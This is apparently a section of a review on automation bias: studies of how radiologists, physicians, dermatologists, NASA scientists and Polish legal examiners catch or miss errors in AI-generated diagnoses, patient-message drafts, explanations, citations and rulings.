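Physicians can miss an AI's errors even when the AI uses hardly any language. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. Categories 1 and 2 mean the image looks benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. The radiologists saw each mammogram with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

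When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists chose the correct category less than half the time. In the table, d′ is calculated from the average ratings, and any rating that differs from the suggestion counts as a flag. The values are minimums because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | d′ (at least) |
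|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −0.02 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.21 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.81 |

All three groups of radiologists departed from about one in five of the correct suggestions, so they were not following the suggestions blindly. But the very experienced group corrected more than twice as many of the wrong suggestions as the inexperienced group. Experience therefore seems to have made radiologists better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones, rather than more sceptical of suggestions in general.

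These figures compare radiologists' scores after right and wrong suggestions, but don't include their scores without a suggestion. The right suggestions probably helped, so radiologists working alone might have scored below 80%. In that case, the harm from a wrong suggestion would be smaller than the table implies.

In a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans, once with an AI's marks and once without. The AI had marked harmless features in some scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without the marks, but in only 23.3% with them. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%, but each group contributed only 30 readings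 in each condition, so this is weak evidence that long experience fully protects readers from the AI's errors.

An AI can also mislead radiologists by marking nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists typically detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked less often and more briefly in those cases. Less scrutiny and more missed errors are the last two steps of the register-matching hypothesis, but here they happened without any text.

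The mammogram suggestions used radiologists' professional language only in that they were BI-RADS categories. A single digit has no phrasing that a reader could find fluent or mistake for a colleague's. Large automation bias can clearly arise without such phrasing. If experts miss most of the errors in a fluent AI answer, they might have missed many of them in clumsy prose or in a bare rating.

### Wrong advice from language models

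In newer experiments, researchers have given physicians wrong advice from language models, usually with some text. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) had 20 radiology residents assess 15 invented breast cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases as structured reports, and two radiologists checked them. The residents saw no images. Each report came with an estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation by the AI. About half of the estimates each resident saw were wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points.

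Ten of the residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The table shows how often each group recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check a year later.

| Residents | AI estimate right | AI estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage, cancers only | 92.0% | 48.0% |
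| Advanced, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced, cancers only | 88.0% | 96.0% |

The advanced residents were almost unaffected, whereas very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were often misled. One possible reason is that the residents' reports already described the findings in words. A resident who understood the description could see that it contradicted the AI's estimate, while a radiologist looking at a mammogram must first decide what the image shows. Wrong advice was also more common in the residents' experiment, which may have kept them alert. Bottoms and colleagues found that people in the Moses experiments caught more errors when errors were more frequent.

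Residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents' median rating was 5 for right estimates and 1 for wrong ones. The early-stage residents' medians were 4 and 3. The early-stage residents seem to have felt some doubt about the wrong estimates but often accepted them anyway, like the people in Beucler and colleagues' experiment who were less confident when they missed an error.

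All of the cases used the same professional format, so the experiment shows how training affects automation bias but not how register affects it. The patients were invented and had no biopsy results, so the correct answers were the two radiologists' joint opinion.

Longer advice can mislead qualified physicians too, even after training in AI use. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly assigned half of them, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

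Three physicians scored the diagnoses, supporting evidence and proposed next steps without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about twice that much. The participating physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

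The study had no group without AI, so it is unclear whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Some of the gap may have arisen because correct recommendations helped the other group.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and calls the danger a "fluency trap". But Qazi and colleagues did not vary the fluency of the recommendations, which came from the same model in both groups. The physicians might have followed a bare list of wrong diagnoses just as often. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers it plausible, but not directly tested, that fluent language worsens automation bias.

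Physicians don't always accept a fluent model's answers, either. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If its prose had been enough to persuade physicians, those with access should have scored much closer to 92%. However, they may have prompted it less effectively than the researchers did and so received worse answers.

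### Drafts in the physician's own voice

Many health systems now use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages to their doctors. The physician edits the draft and sends it under her own name, so the model has to write as she would to a patient. This register differs from clinical shorthand, but she uses it every day.

Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors in such drafts in a 2025 study, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, and edited the replies before "sending" them in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

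- One had a typo in the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to make an adequate correction, according to a summary by epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average and that only one dealt with all four.

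Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. For each error, another four to eight edited the draft but did not fix the problem. They had evidently engaged with the text to some extent, so carelessness alone may not explain why they missed the error.

Physicians missed wrong details about as often as failures of judgement. The misspelt drug name resembles the errors in the Moses experiments, because a reader can accept a word that is close enough to the right one. That explanation fits the child's case less well, because a reply about stomach viruses can be accurate in every sentence and still be dangerous. A physician can only notice the danger by thinking about the patient's symptoms again. The study had only one or two examples of each kind of error, so it can't show whether one kind is generally harder to catch.

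After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. All but one of the 20 had sent at least one message containing an error, including at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, a favourable opinion of the AI's output did not reliably indicate that someone had caught its mistakes.

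Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Errors may be even rarer in practice than in the simulation, where 22% of the drafts had them. But physicians have more reason to be careful when they are writing to a real child's parents.

The physicians' hit rate was about one-third, but a false alarm rate is hard to define for editing. A physician may rewrite a correct sentence because she prefers her own phrasing, not because she thinks it's wrong. To calculate d′, researchers would have to ask physicians to mark suspected errors separately from other changes.

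More importantly, Biro and colleagues did not compare the AI drafts with drafts written by people. Physicians might have missed just as many errors in replies drafted by a nurse, or overlooked the blood clot when writing a reply from scratch. The study also did not compare drafts in the physician's voice with drafts in another style, such as a list of points to cover. It shows that physicians can miss dangerous errors in drafts like these, but not that the physician's voice caused them to miss the errors.

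*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Chen and colleagues that comes closer to the missing comparison. Six cancer specialists answered invented patient messages on their own and with drafts from GPT-4. With the drafts, their replies became longer and more alike, which suggests that the drafts influenced what the specialists wrote as well as saving them typing. About 7% of the unedited drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. However, the replies may also have become more alike because the drafts reminded the specialists of useful points, so greater similarity does not mean that they adopted more errors.

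### What physicians do with drafts in practice

In real clinics, physicians don't use most AI drafts. Hu and colleagues report that clinicians used 12% of the drafts in one health system and 20% in another. In a third, they used 17.5% at first and 35.8% later, and 2.6% of the drafts went out with few or no edits. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians had to deal with every draft. The simulation may therefore overstate how many faulty drafts reach patients, though it may still fairly represent what happens once a physician decides to use one.

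Whether low usage protects patients also depends on which drafts physicians choose. It does if they discard the faulty ones. If they choose the drafts that sound most like their own writing, low usage protects patients only to the extent that those drafts are also more accurate. Usage rates don't show how physicians are choosing.

One study that Hu and colleagues review gives examples of physicians who kept the pleasantries in a draft but rewrote the medical content. This fits the view that experts judge content separately from style. Physicians with access to the drafts also spent longer reading and no less time replying, so they weren't simply approving the drafts. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the study can't show whether the medical content that physicians left unchanged was correct.

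### Drafts that sound like a doctor

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth College (2026) estimated how much editing such drafts need. They collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a large hospital, used 144,000 to train models, and drew their test messages from the rest. A language model compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently, and estimated what the clinician would have to delete and add to turn the draft into that reply. No clinician edited a draft in the study.

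The comparison uses two measures. Precision is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply and could stay. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers. A combined score, called F1, is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

As an invented example, suppose a physician would write four sentences, and two of the ten sentences in a draft cover two of those four. Precision is 2/10, or 0.20, and recall is 2/4, or 0.50, so F1 is about 0.29. Seegmiller and colleagues would interpret this as saving the physician about 29% of the editing.

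Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, had the best F1 score, 0.26, when given instructions that described what clinicians' replies usually contain. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task scored 0.25. These scores are based on 100 partly synthetic messages, not the full collection of 146,000.

When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, the score was only 0.24. Clinicians agreed with each other about as little as they agreed with the best models, so the score mostly measures differences in what people choose to write, and a low score does not mean that three-quarters of a draft was wrong. An extra sentence lowers the score by the same amount whether it is harmless or dangerous.

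Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, summed up the results in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*: "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one". The contents of the replies give this some support. The table shows the estimated share of replies containing each type of content. The model figures are averages for three small open models, before and after fine-tuning (further training) on the clinicians' 144,000 exchanges.

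| Content | Clinicians | Models without adaptation | Models fine-tuned on clinicians' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 97% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 2% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 23% |
| Treatment or test plans | 19% | 82% | 26% |

Without adaptation, the models expressed empathy about as often as clinicians did, but they gave assessments and plans far more often and hardly ever asked a question. Fine-tuning is the method closest to register matching, because it teaches a model to write as these clinicians do. It brought the frequency of assessments and plans much closer to the clinicians' level, but the models still asked almost no questions. Part of the gap may arise because clinicians wrote the training replies during normal work, while many of the clinicians' replies in the table came from paid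 experts with guidance on what to include.

Another form of training rewarded drafts for covering the types of content in clinicians' replies, and it raised the share with questions about symptoms to 29%. So training can reduce the lack of questions. The lack still shows that a model can learn a physician's manner without learning when she would need more information.

A missing question is also hard to notice. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft said that the medication might require changes to her diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft was obviously false, and a physician who read it first might have agreed that diet was worth mentioning and sent it.

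Seegmiller and colleagues' method can't show whether that would happen, because it assumes that the physician already knows what she wants to write and will edit the draft until it matches. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians saw the draft before they had written anything, and most of them left serious errors in place. A high estimate of how much editing a draft needs is therefore not evidence that physicians will notice its errors.

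This difference suggests that physicians might catch more errors if they decided what to say before they read the draft. Sánchez recommends that clinicians do something similar in diagnosis, forming their own hypotheses before consulting an AI and looking into any disagreement, but presents this as a concept without evidence that it improves outcomes. Deciding first would also take some of the time that drafts are supposed to save. Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the Dartmouth study, guesses that drafts won't help substantially until physicians need to edit less than 30% of the content.

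## Radiologists and dermatologists reading AI explanations and citations

Radiologists read AI advice in three formats and most often accepted wrong diagnoses when the advice was a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually with the most likely first. Doctors learn to think in such lists as students, so a model that answers with one uses the profession's own format.

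Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave the same 20 cases to 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each case consisted of a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed their own diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4, including its mistakes. The researchers asked GPT-4 for only a diagnosis, for a list of five possible diagnoses with explanations, or for a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

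In one case, a 59-year-old woman had pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye and signs of cancer in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. GPT-4's short answer was metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in that eye, and its step-by-step answer was metastatic ocular melanoma. Its differential diagnosis listed five conditions, with metastatic carcinoma first, and did not include melanoma.

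The table compares the formats. Gains marked with an asterisk could easily be due to chance. Some entries are ranges because the researchers separated cases with right explanations from cases with wrong ones.

| Format | Average length | GPT-4's (first) diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points* | 81–90% | 25–31% |
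| Differential | 209 words | 65% | 2.5 points* | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

To calculate d′ and c, we can treat a radiologist's diagnosis that differs from GPT-4's as a flag. If we include only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right or both wrong, d′ is about 1.8 and c about 0.4 for the short and step-by-step answers, compared with 0.3 and 1.0 for the differential. Radiologists rejected right diagnoses about equally often in all three formats (9% to 12%), but rejected far fewer wrong ones in the differential. This resembles the "worse at discriminating" case in the earlier worked example.

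### Is the professional format to blame?

A register includes document formats as well as vocabulary, so this result could mean that a familiar format makes experts less careful. But the formats also differed in other ways.

Length is the easiest explanation to rule out. The step-by-step answers were almost as long as the differentials, yet radiologists followed wrong diagnoses from the step-by-step answers less than half as often.

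The number of diagnoses is a more plausible explanation. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so a reader stops looking for a sixth. They cite research from the 1970s in which people tended not to notice branches missing from fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. In the melanoma case, a radiologist could have compared the five diagnoses, chosen the best one, and still been wrong.

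However, GPT-4 did list the right diagnosis in most cases, putting it first in 13 of the 20 and second in another three. So in three of the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists could have found the right one listed second. The reasons GPT-4 gave may have discouraged them from choosing it. In the melanoma case, GPT-4 called carcinoma the "best fit" and explained why each of the other diagnoses was less likely. Comments like these would have made a correct second diagnosis look less likely too.

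GPT-4 also made mistakes in different cases depending on the format. Its main diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the differential, five with the short answer and four with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists without AI might have made some of the same mistakes, because some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others. So a radiologist giving the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 doesn't prove that GPT-4 caused the mistake.

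How much of the gap the difference between cases could explain depends on how many cases GPT-4 got wrong in both formats. If the four cases it got wrong step by step were also among the seven it got wrong in the differential, and radiologists followed it 30% of the time in those four cases either way, the overall rate for the differential would be at most 60%, even if every radiologist had followed it in the other three. The actual rate was at least 66%, so the format would have to explain part of the gap. But if the wrong cases mostly didn't overlap, the difference between cases could explain all of it. The data are public, so researchers could check this and count how often the radiologists without AI made the same mistakes.

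Even if the differential format did mislead the radiologists, its familiarity may not have been the reason. All three answers in the melanoma case used clinical vocabulary, such as "hepatic masses" and "lymphadenopathy". The step-by-step answer also had headings such as "Clinical Presentation" and "Imaging Findings", much like a published case report, so it is hard to argue that only the differential was in the radiologists' register.

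*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing familiarity. In the study, 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions with an AI that presented its explanations as highlighted text, a table, a decision tree or a flowchart. The layouts organised the information differently but added no new evidence. Participants trusted highlighted text most, rating it 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.02 for tables. It was also the most popular layout, and some participants said they chose it because it was familiar or fitted how clinicians normally read.

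The layout had no significant effect on accuracy. The doctors were right in 96.4% of cases with highlighted text and 96.8% with tables, a difference of about one case in 220. But with only three possible answers and so few mistakes, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The results suggest that a familiar format can increase doctors' trust, but they don't show whether that trust leads doctors to miss errors.

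### What visible reasoning lets an expert check

If a diagnosis is wrong, the explanation for it should contain a false statement or a step that doesn't follow. An expert may notice the flaw even if the diagnosis seems plausible.

In the melanoma case, one of GPT-4's steps was headed "Pathological Confirmation". The text below it mentioned that surgeons had removed the eye partly to obtain tissue, but gave no laboratory result. A radiologist who read this step carefully could see that it did not confirm the diagnosis. The diagnosis was right, but noticing the same kind of gap could help a radiologist catch a wrong one.

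An invented example shows when this should help. Suppose a radiologist has a 50% chance of rejecting a wrong diagnosis that comes without reasoning. If she also sees two faulty steps and has an independent 20% chance of noticing each, her chance of catching the error is:

1 − (0.50 × 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.68

But the rest of the explanation may persuade her. If it lowers her chance of rejecting the diagnosis itself from 50% to 20%, her overall chance falls to 49%, so the explanation does slightly more harm than good.

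According to *Medical diagnoses* (2026), an article from LMU Munich, where several of the researchers work, step-by-step explanations made physicians more likely to recognise errors. This is true only when those explanations are compared with differential diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with short answers as with step-by-step explanations. The short answers often contained some reasoning too, so the experiment mostly compared brief explanations with detailed ones.

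The radiologists also showed little sign of checking the steps in GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. When its diagnosis was right, they followed it in 94.0% of cases where the explanation was faulty and 90.8% of cases where it was sound. They may have judged the diagnosis against the scan and paid less attention to the explanation.

The step-by-step group did better partly because GPT-4 was right in one more case than it was for the short-answer group. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, the radiologists' odds of a right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the short answer. The researchers also compared only the cases in which GPT-4 did equally well in every format. On those cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the differential, 89.6% with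 the short answer and 77.6% without AI, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Judging by these percentages, only eight cases qualified. The radiologists did so well on them that GPT-4 was probably right in all eight, so we can learn little from this comparison about catching errors.

The radiologists found the formats about equally helpful, so asking them which they preferred would not have revealed the difference in how often they followed wrong advice.

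Other studies of explanations also have mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with an AI's diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment in which laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed skin lesions. Wrong AI advice reduced laypeople's accuracy by 14.6% on its own and by 21.1% with a written explanation. Physicians were much harder to sway. Explanations didn't make them significantly more accurate than seeing the AI's prediction alone, but did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

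This supports the idea that experts can use an explanation to check an answer, whereas laypeople are more likely to be persuaded by it.

### Changing an answer after reading the sources

Citations offer a different kind of check, because a reader can compare the AI's answer with a text that the AI didn't write. To find out whether such a check works, researchers need to know what a person thought before seeing the AI's answer. Two measures use this information:

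RSR = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

RAIR = right answers adopted ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

A cardiologist's relative self-reliance (RSR) goes up if she correctly chooses warfarin and keeps that answer after a model recommends apixaban. Her relative AI reliance (RAIR) goes up if she first chooses the wrong drug and switches to the right one on the model's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly, which requires both measures to be high. Neither measure covers cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake from the start.

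Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used these measures with 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology, including three still in specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system built on the open model Llama 4 Scout, with passages it cited from clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

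CORA showed only the option it had chosen and wrote no explanation. The expert language came from passages that specialists had written for other specialists, so it was authentic even when CORA's answer was wrong. The researchers hid the names of the sources so that a famous textbook would not influence the ratings.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

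The table shows how the physicians responded when they disagreed with CORA and either they or CORA was right. For d′ and c, a hit is keeping a correct answer despite wrong advice, and a false alarm is not adopting correct advice.

| Physician's rating of the passages | RAIR | RSR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 0.34 | 0.56 |
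| None supports it | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 0.99 | −0.91 |
| All | 64.3% (110 of 171) | 64.6% (31 of 48) | 0.74 | 0.00 |

Physicians gave up a right answer about two-thirds of the time when they thought a passage supported a wrong one, but almost never when they saw no support for it. The large difference in c suggests that physicians were much less willing to object when they saw support. They may also have been worse at telling right advice from wrong, but the difference in d′ could easily be due to chance.

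The fall in RSR is unlikely to be due to chance, but it rests on only 48 decisions, so its true size is uncertain. It is also a correlation, because each physician judged whether the passages were convincing after seeing CORA's answer. Chanda and colleagues did not control which wrong answers came with convincing passages.

A convincing passage may have changed the physician's mind. But a physician who had already decided that CORA was right might also have read the passage more generously, even though she had been told to rate the passages separately from the answer. Hard questions could produce the same pattern, because a physician who is unsure of her own answer may be more likely both to see support in an ambiguous passage and to change her mind.

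Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in AI answers. This is better evidence that citations themselves can raise trust, but the participants weren't experts, and the experiment measured the trust they reported, not whether they accepted errors.

A cited passage can seem to support an answer because it covers the right disease and drug, even if it doesn't establish the claim. In the apixaban example, a model might cite a real guideline passage recommending apixaban for atrial fibrillation. If the passage doesn't mention mechanical valves, it doesn't support the answer, but a hurried cardiologist might accept it because nearly everything matches. Psychologists use similar partial matching to explain the Moses illusion, though here the reader compares the answer with a text instead of her memory.

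### Whether the physicians were wrong to trust the citations

The citations contained real information about whether CORA was right, so the physicians had reason to use them. Chanda and colleagues had three physicians rate the passages for 192 questions and took the majority view. CORA was right in 92.9% of the cases where at least one passage seemed to support its answer and 65.8% of the cases where none did. These figures imply that about 85% of its right answers and 46% of its wrong ones had apparent support, so a right answer was about 1.9 times as likely as a wrong one to have it. In the earlier invented example of a model that writes well whether or not it is right, the corresponding ratio for good vocabulary was only 1.03.

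The physicians might have scored higher by deferring more. CORA was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements in the table. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 141, so always adopting CORA's answer would have given them 30 more right answers. Even when they saw no support, CORA was right in 50 of 75 disagreements.

The lost answers can still cause harm. A physician who always deferred would have an RSR of zero and catch none of CORA's errors. If replacing a right treatment with a wrong one does more damage than failing to correct a mistake, the policy with the best average score may not be the safest. Chanda and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for cases in which the AI is wrong, and suggest testing systems that show whether a source proves an answer or merely covers the same subject.

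The physicians in this experiment decided what they thought before they read the AI's advice, as some have suggested physicians should, and still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. Deciding first may help, but it does not guarantee that an expert will stand by her decision. It may also make the advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped general practitioners when they came early, but hardly at all once the practitioners had formed hypotheses. The dermatology physicians benefited from late advice, but Chanda and colleagues did not test whether earlier advice would have helped more.

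### Dermatologists who seldom changed their minds

Dermatologists in another study were much less willing to give up right answers. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years of experience in the field classified images of skin lesions before and after seeing an AI's prediction on a slider. The AI was wrong in five of the 24 cases.

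*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed these data as part of a proposed "stress test" of how well people perform when AI advice becomes unreliable. The average RSR was 0.851, compared with 0.646 for Chanda and colleagues' physicians. In the five cases with wrong advice, the dermatologists' accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9% after they saw the advice.

The dermatologists mostly kept their first answer, whatever the advice. They adopted the AI's answer about 10% of the time when they were wrong and it was right (average RAIR 0.100), and they gave up a right answer for wrong advice about 15% of the time. So although they resisted most of the AI's errors, they weren't selectively rejecting them.

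Liu also reanalysed an experiment in which 244 non-experts judged art. Their RSR was lower (0.666) and their RAIR higher (0.306), and wrong advice lowered their accuracy from 51.2% to 34.0%. The people who did best when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. Liu therefore argues that a stress test should always report results for both wrong and right advice, since people can appear resilient by ignoring the AI.

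Chanda and colleagues' physicians, who read expert prose, changed their minds more often than the dermatologists, who saw only a slider, but the prose may not be the reason. The passages also gave the physicians evidence, and their questions were about written cases instead of images. An expert may be readier to doubt her memory of a guideline than what she sees in an image. Radiologists in the earlier mammogram study also often followed wrong advice that came with no prose.

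### Experts who don't check the references

Chanda and colleagues required physicians to rate every passage before continuing. Experts who can skip the references may not look at them.

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) watched ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center judge AI answers to questions about papers the experts had written themselves. The experts also had 10 to 45 years of research experience, so few people could have been better qualified to find mistakes. They read the answers for the first time during the session and thought aloud as they read.

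Only one of the ten experts set out to check whether the citations were correct. Another happened to notice a mistake in their own name. The citations came from Mixtral, an older open model that often invented parts of otherwise real references, such as authors, journal names and the codes that identify papers online.

The experts paid more attention to the science. All ten found at least one misinterpretation of their work without prompting. In one answer about diffractive optics, devices that shape light by diffraction, the model listed reflection, refraction and absorption among the processes involved. The answer sounds technical and all three processes are real, but the expert knew the subject and still objected that they are not the principle behind these devices.

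The experts then went through the answers again with a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues list eight experts in their results table as finding invented citation details at this stage, but only five in their text. Either number is a large increase, but some of it may have come from reading the answers a second time. The experts also found the checklist tiring, which would limit its use in everyday work.

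Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not plant errors or count every mistake in the answers, so we don't know what share of the scientific or citation errors the experts caught. They suggest that the experts overlooked the citations because the experts didn't know that models invent them and because checking takes time. Neither reason depends on whether the answer uses expert language. A false scientific claim can conflict with something an expert already knows, but a false page number usually doesn't, so the expert has to look it up however the answer is written.

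## How lawyers and consultants check AI work

Three AI-written rulings in a Polish legal exam scored 7, 7 and 3 out of 10 for language, but all three scored 0 out of 30 for their use of the law. The examiners followed a scheme with separate marks for style and substance, which most professionals who check AI work don't have. A lawyer may just read a draft before a deadline, and a consultant may ask the model to justify its answer. The evidence on these three kinds of checking is about whether experts scrutinise AI text and catch its errors. None of it compares professional wording with plain wording, so it can't show whether the wording makes a difference.

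### Separate marks for style and substance

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the exam that lawyers take to join Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model. In the written part, candidates have two hours to write a ruling. The case was about a public buyer that had rejected a company's offer, which included an incomplete document. The company should have won, because the buyer should have asked it for the missing material.

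The official exam committee marked the rulings by its usual scheme, which gives 90 points for substance and 10 for language and style. Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark them, using the criteria and the correct legal analysis. Each cell of the table gives the committee's mark, then GPT-4o's.

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the ruling (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
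| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic and wording of the decision (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

To pass, a candidate needs at least 50 points and no fundamental errors. By the committee's marks, all three rulings failed on both counts.

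The scheme counts structure as substance, but structure includes document format, so it is also partly register. GPT-4.1 scored 25 out of 30 for structure and language combined, and 5 out of 60 for law and facts.

The committee found that GPT-4.1 had cited earlier rulings with little bearing on the case and invented a legal problem that didn't arise from the facts. The models also misapplied real provisions and cited some that don't exist, such as an Article 514(4) of the procurement law. Claude reached a largely correct result through faulty reasoning, so an examiner who checked only which side won could have missed its errors.

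These marks are evidence that experts can recognise bad law in a text that looks professional. GPT-4.1's ruling looked the most authentic, but the committee gave it fewer points than Claude's for analysing the facts. But Karp and colleagues report that even the committee initially had the impression that the texts were legally valid. The judges remarked that GPT-4.1's ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

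The examiners had to read carefully because they had to look at the legal provisions to give a mark for them, whereas a lawyer reviewing a draft can stop at her first impression. But it is uncertain how much the separate marks helped, since the examiners also knew the right answer and that AI had written the rulings. Karp and colleagues had wanted to hide the rulings' origin, but legal restrictions on disclosing the exam questions prevented this. The judges maintained that knowing the origin didn't bias them, because the rulings were so much worse than those by human candidates.

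To isolate the effect of separate marks, researchers would need a second group of examiners who gave each ruling a single overall mark. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison with AI-written work.

The rulings also did not fully match legal style. The committee found the terminology imprecise, objected to informal abbreviations in GPT-4.1's header, and thought Claude's ruling was structured like a draft outline. These flaws may have made the examiners more alert to legal errors. Current models probably make fewer stylistic mistakes, so examiners would have less warning of any legal errors that remain.

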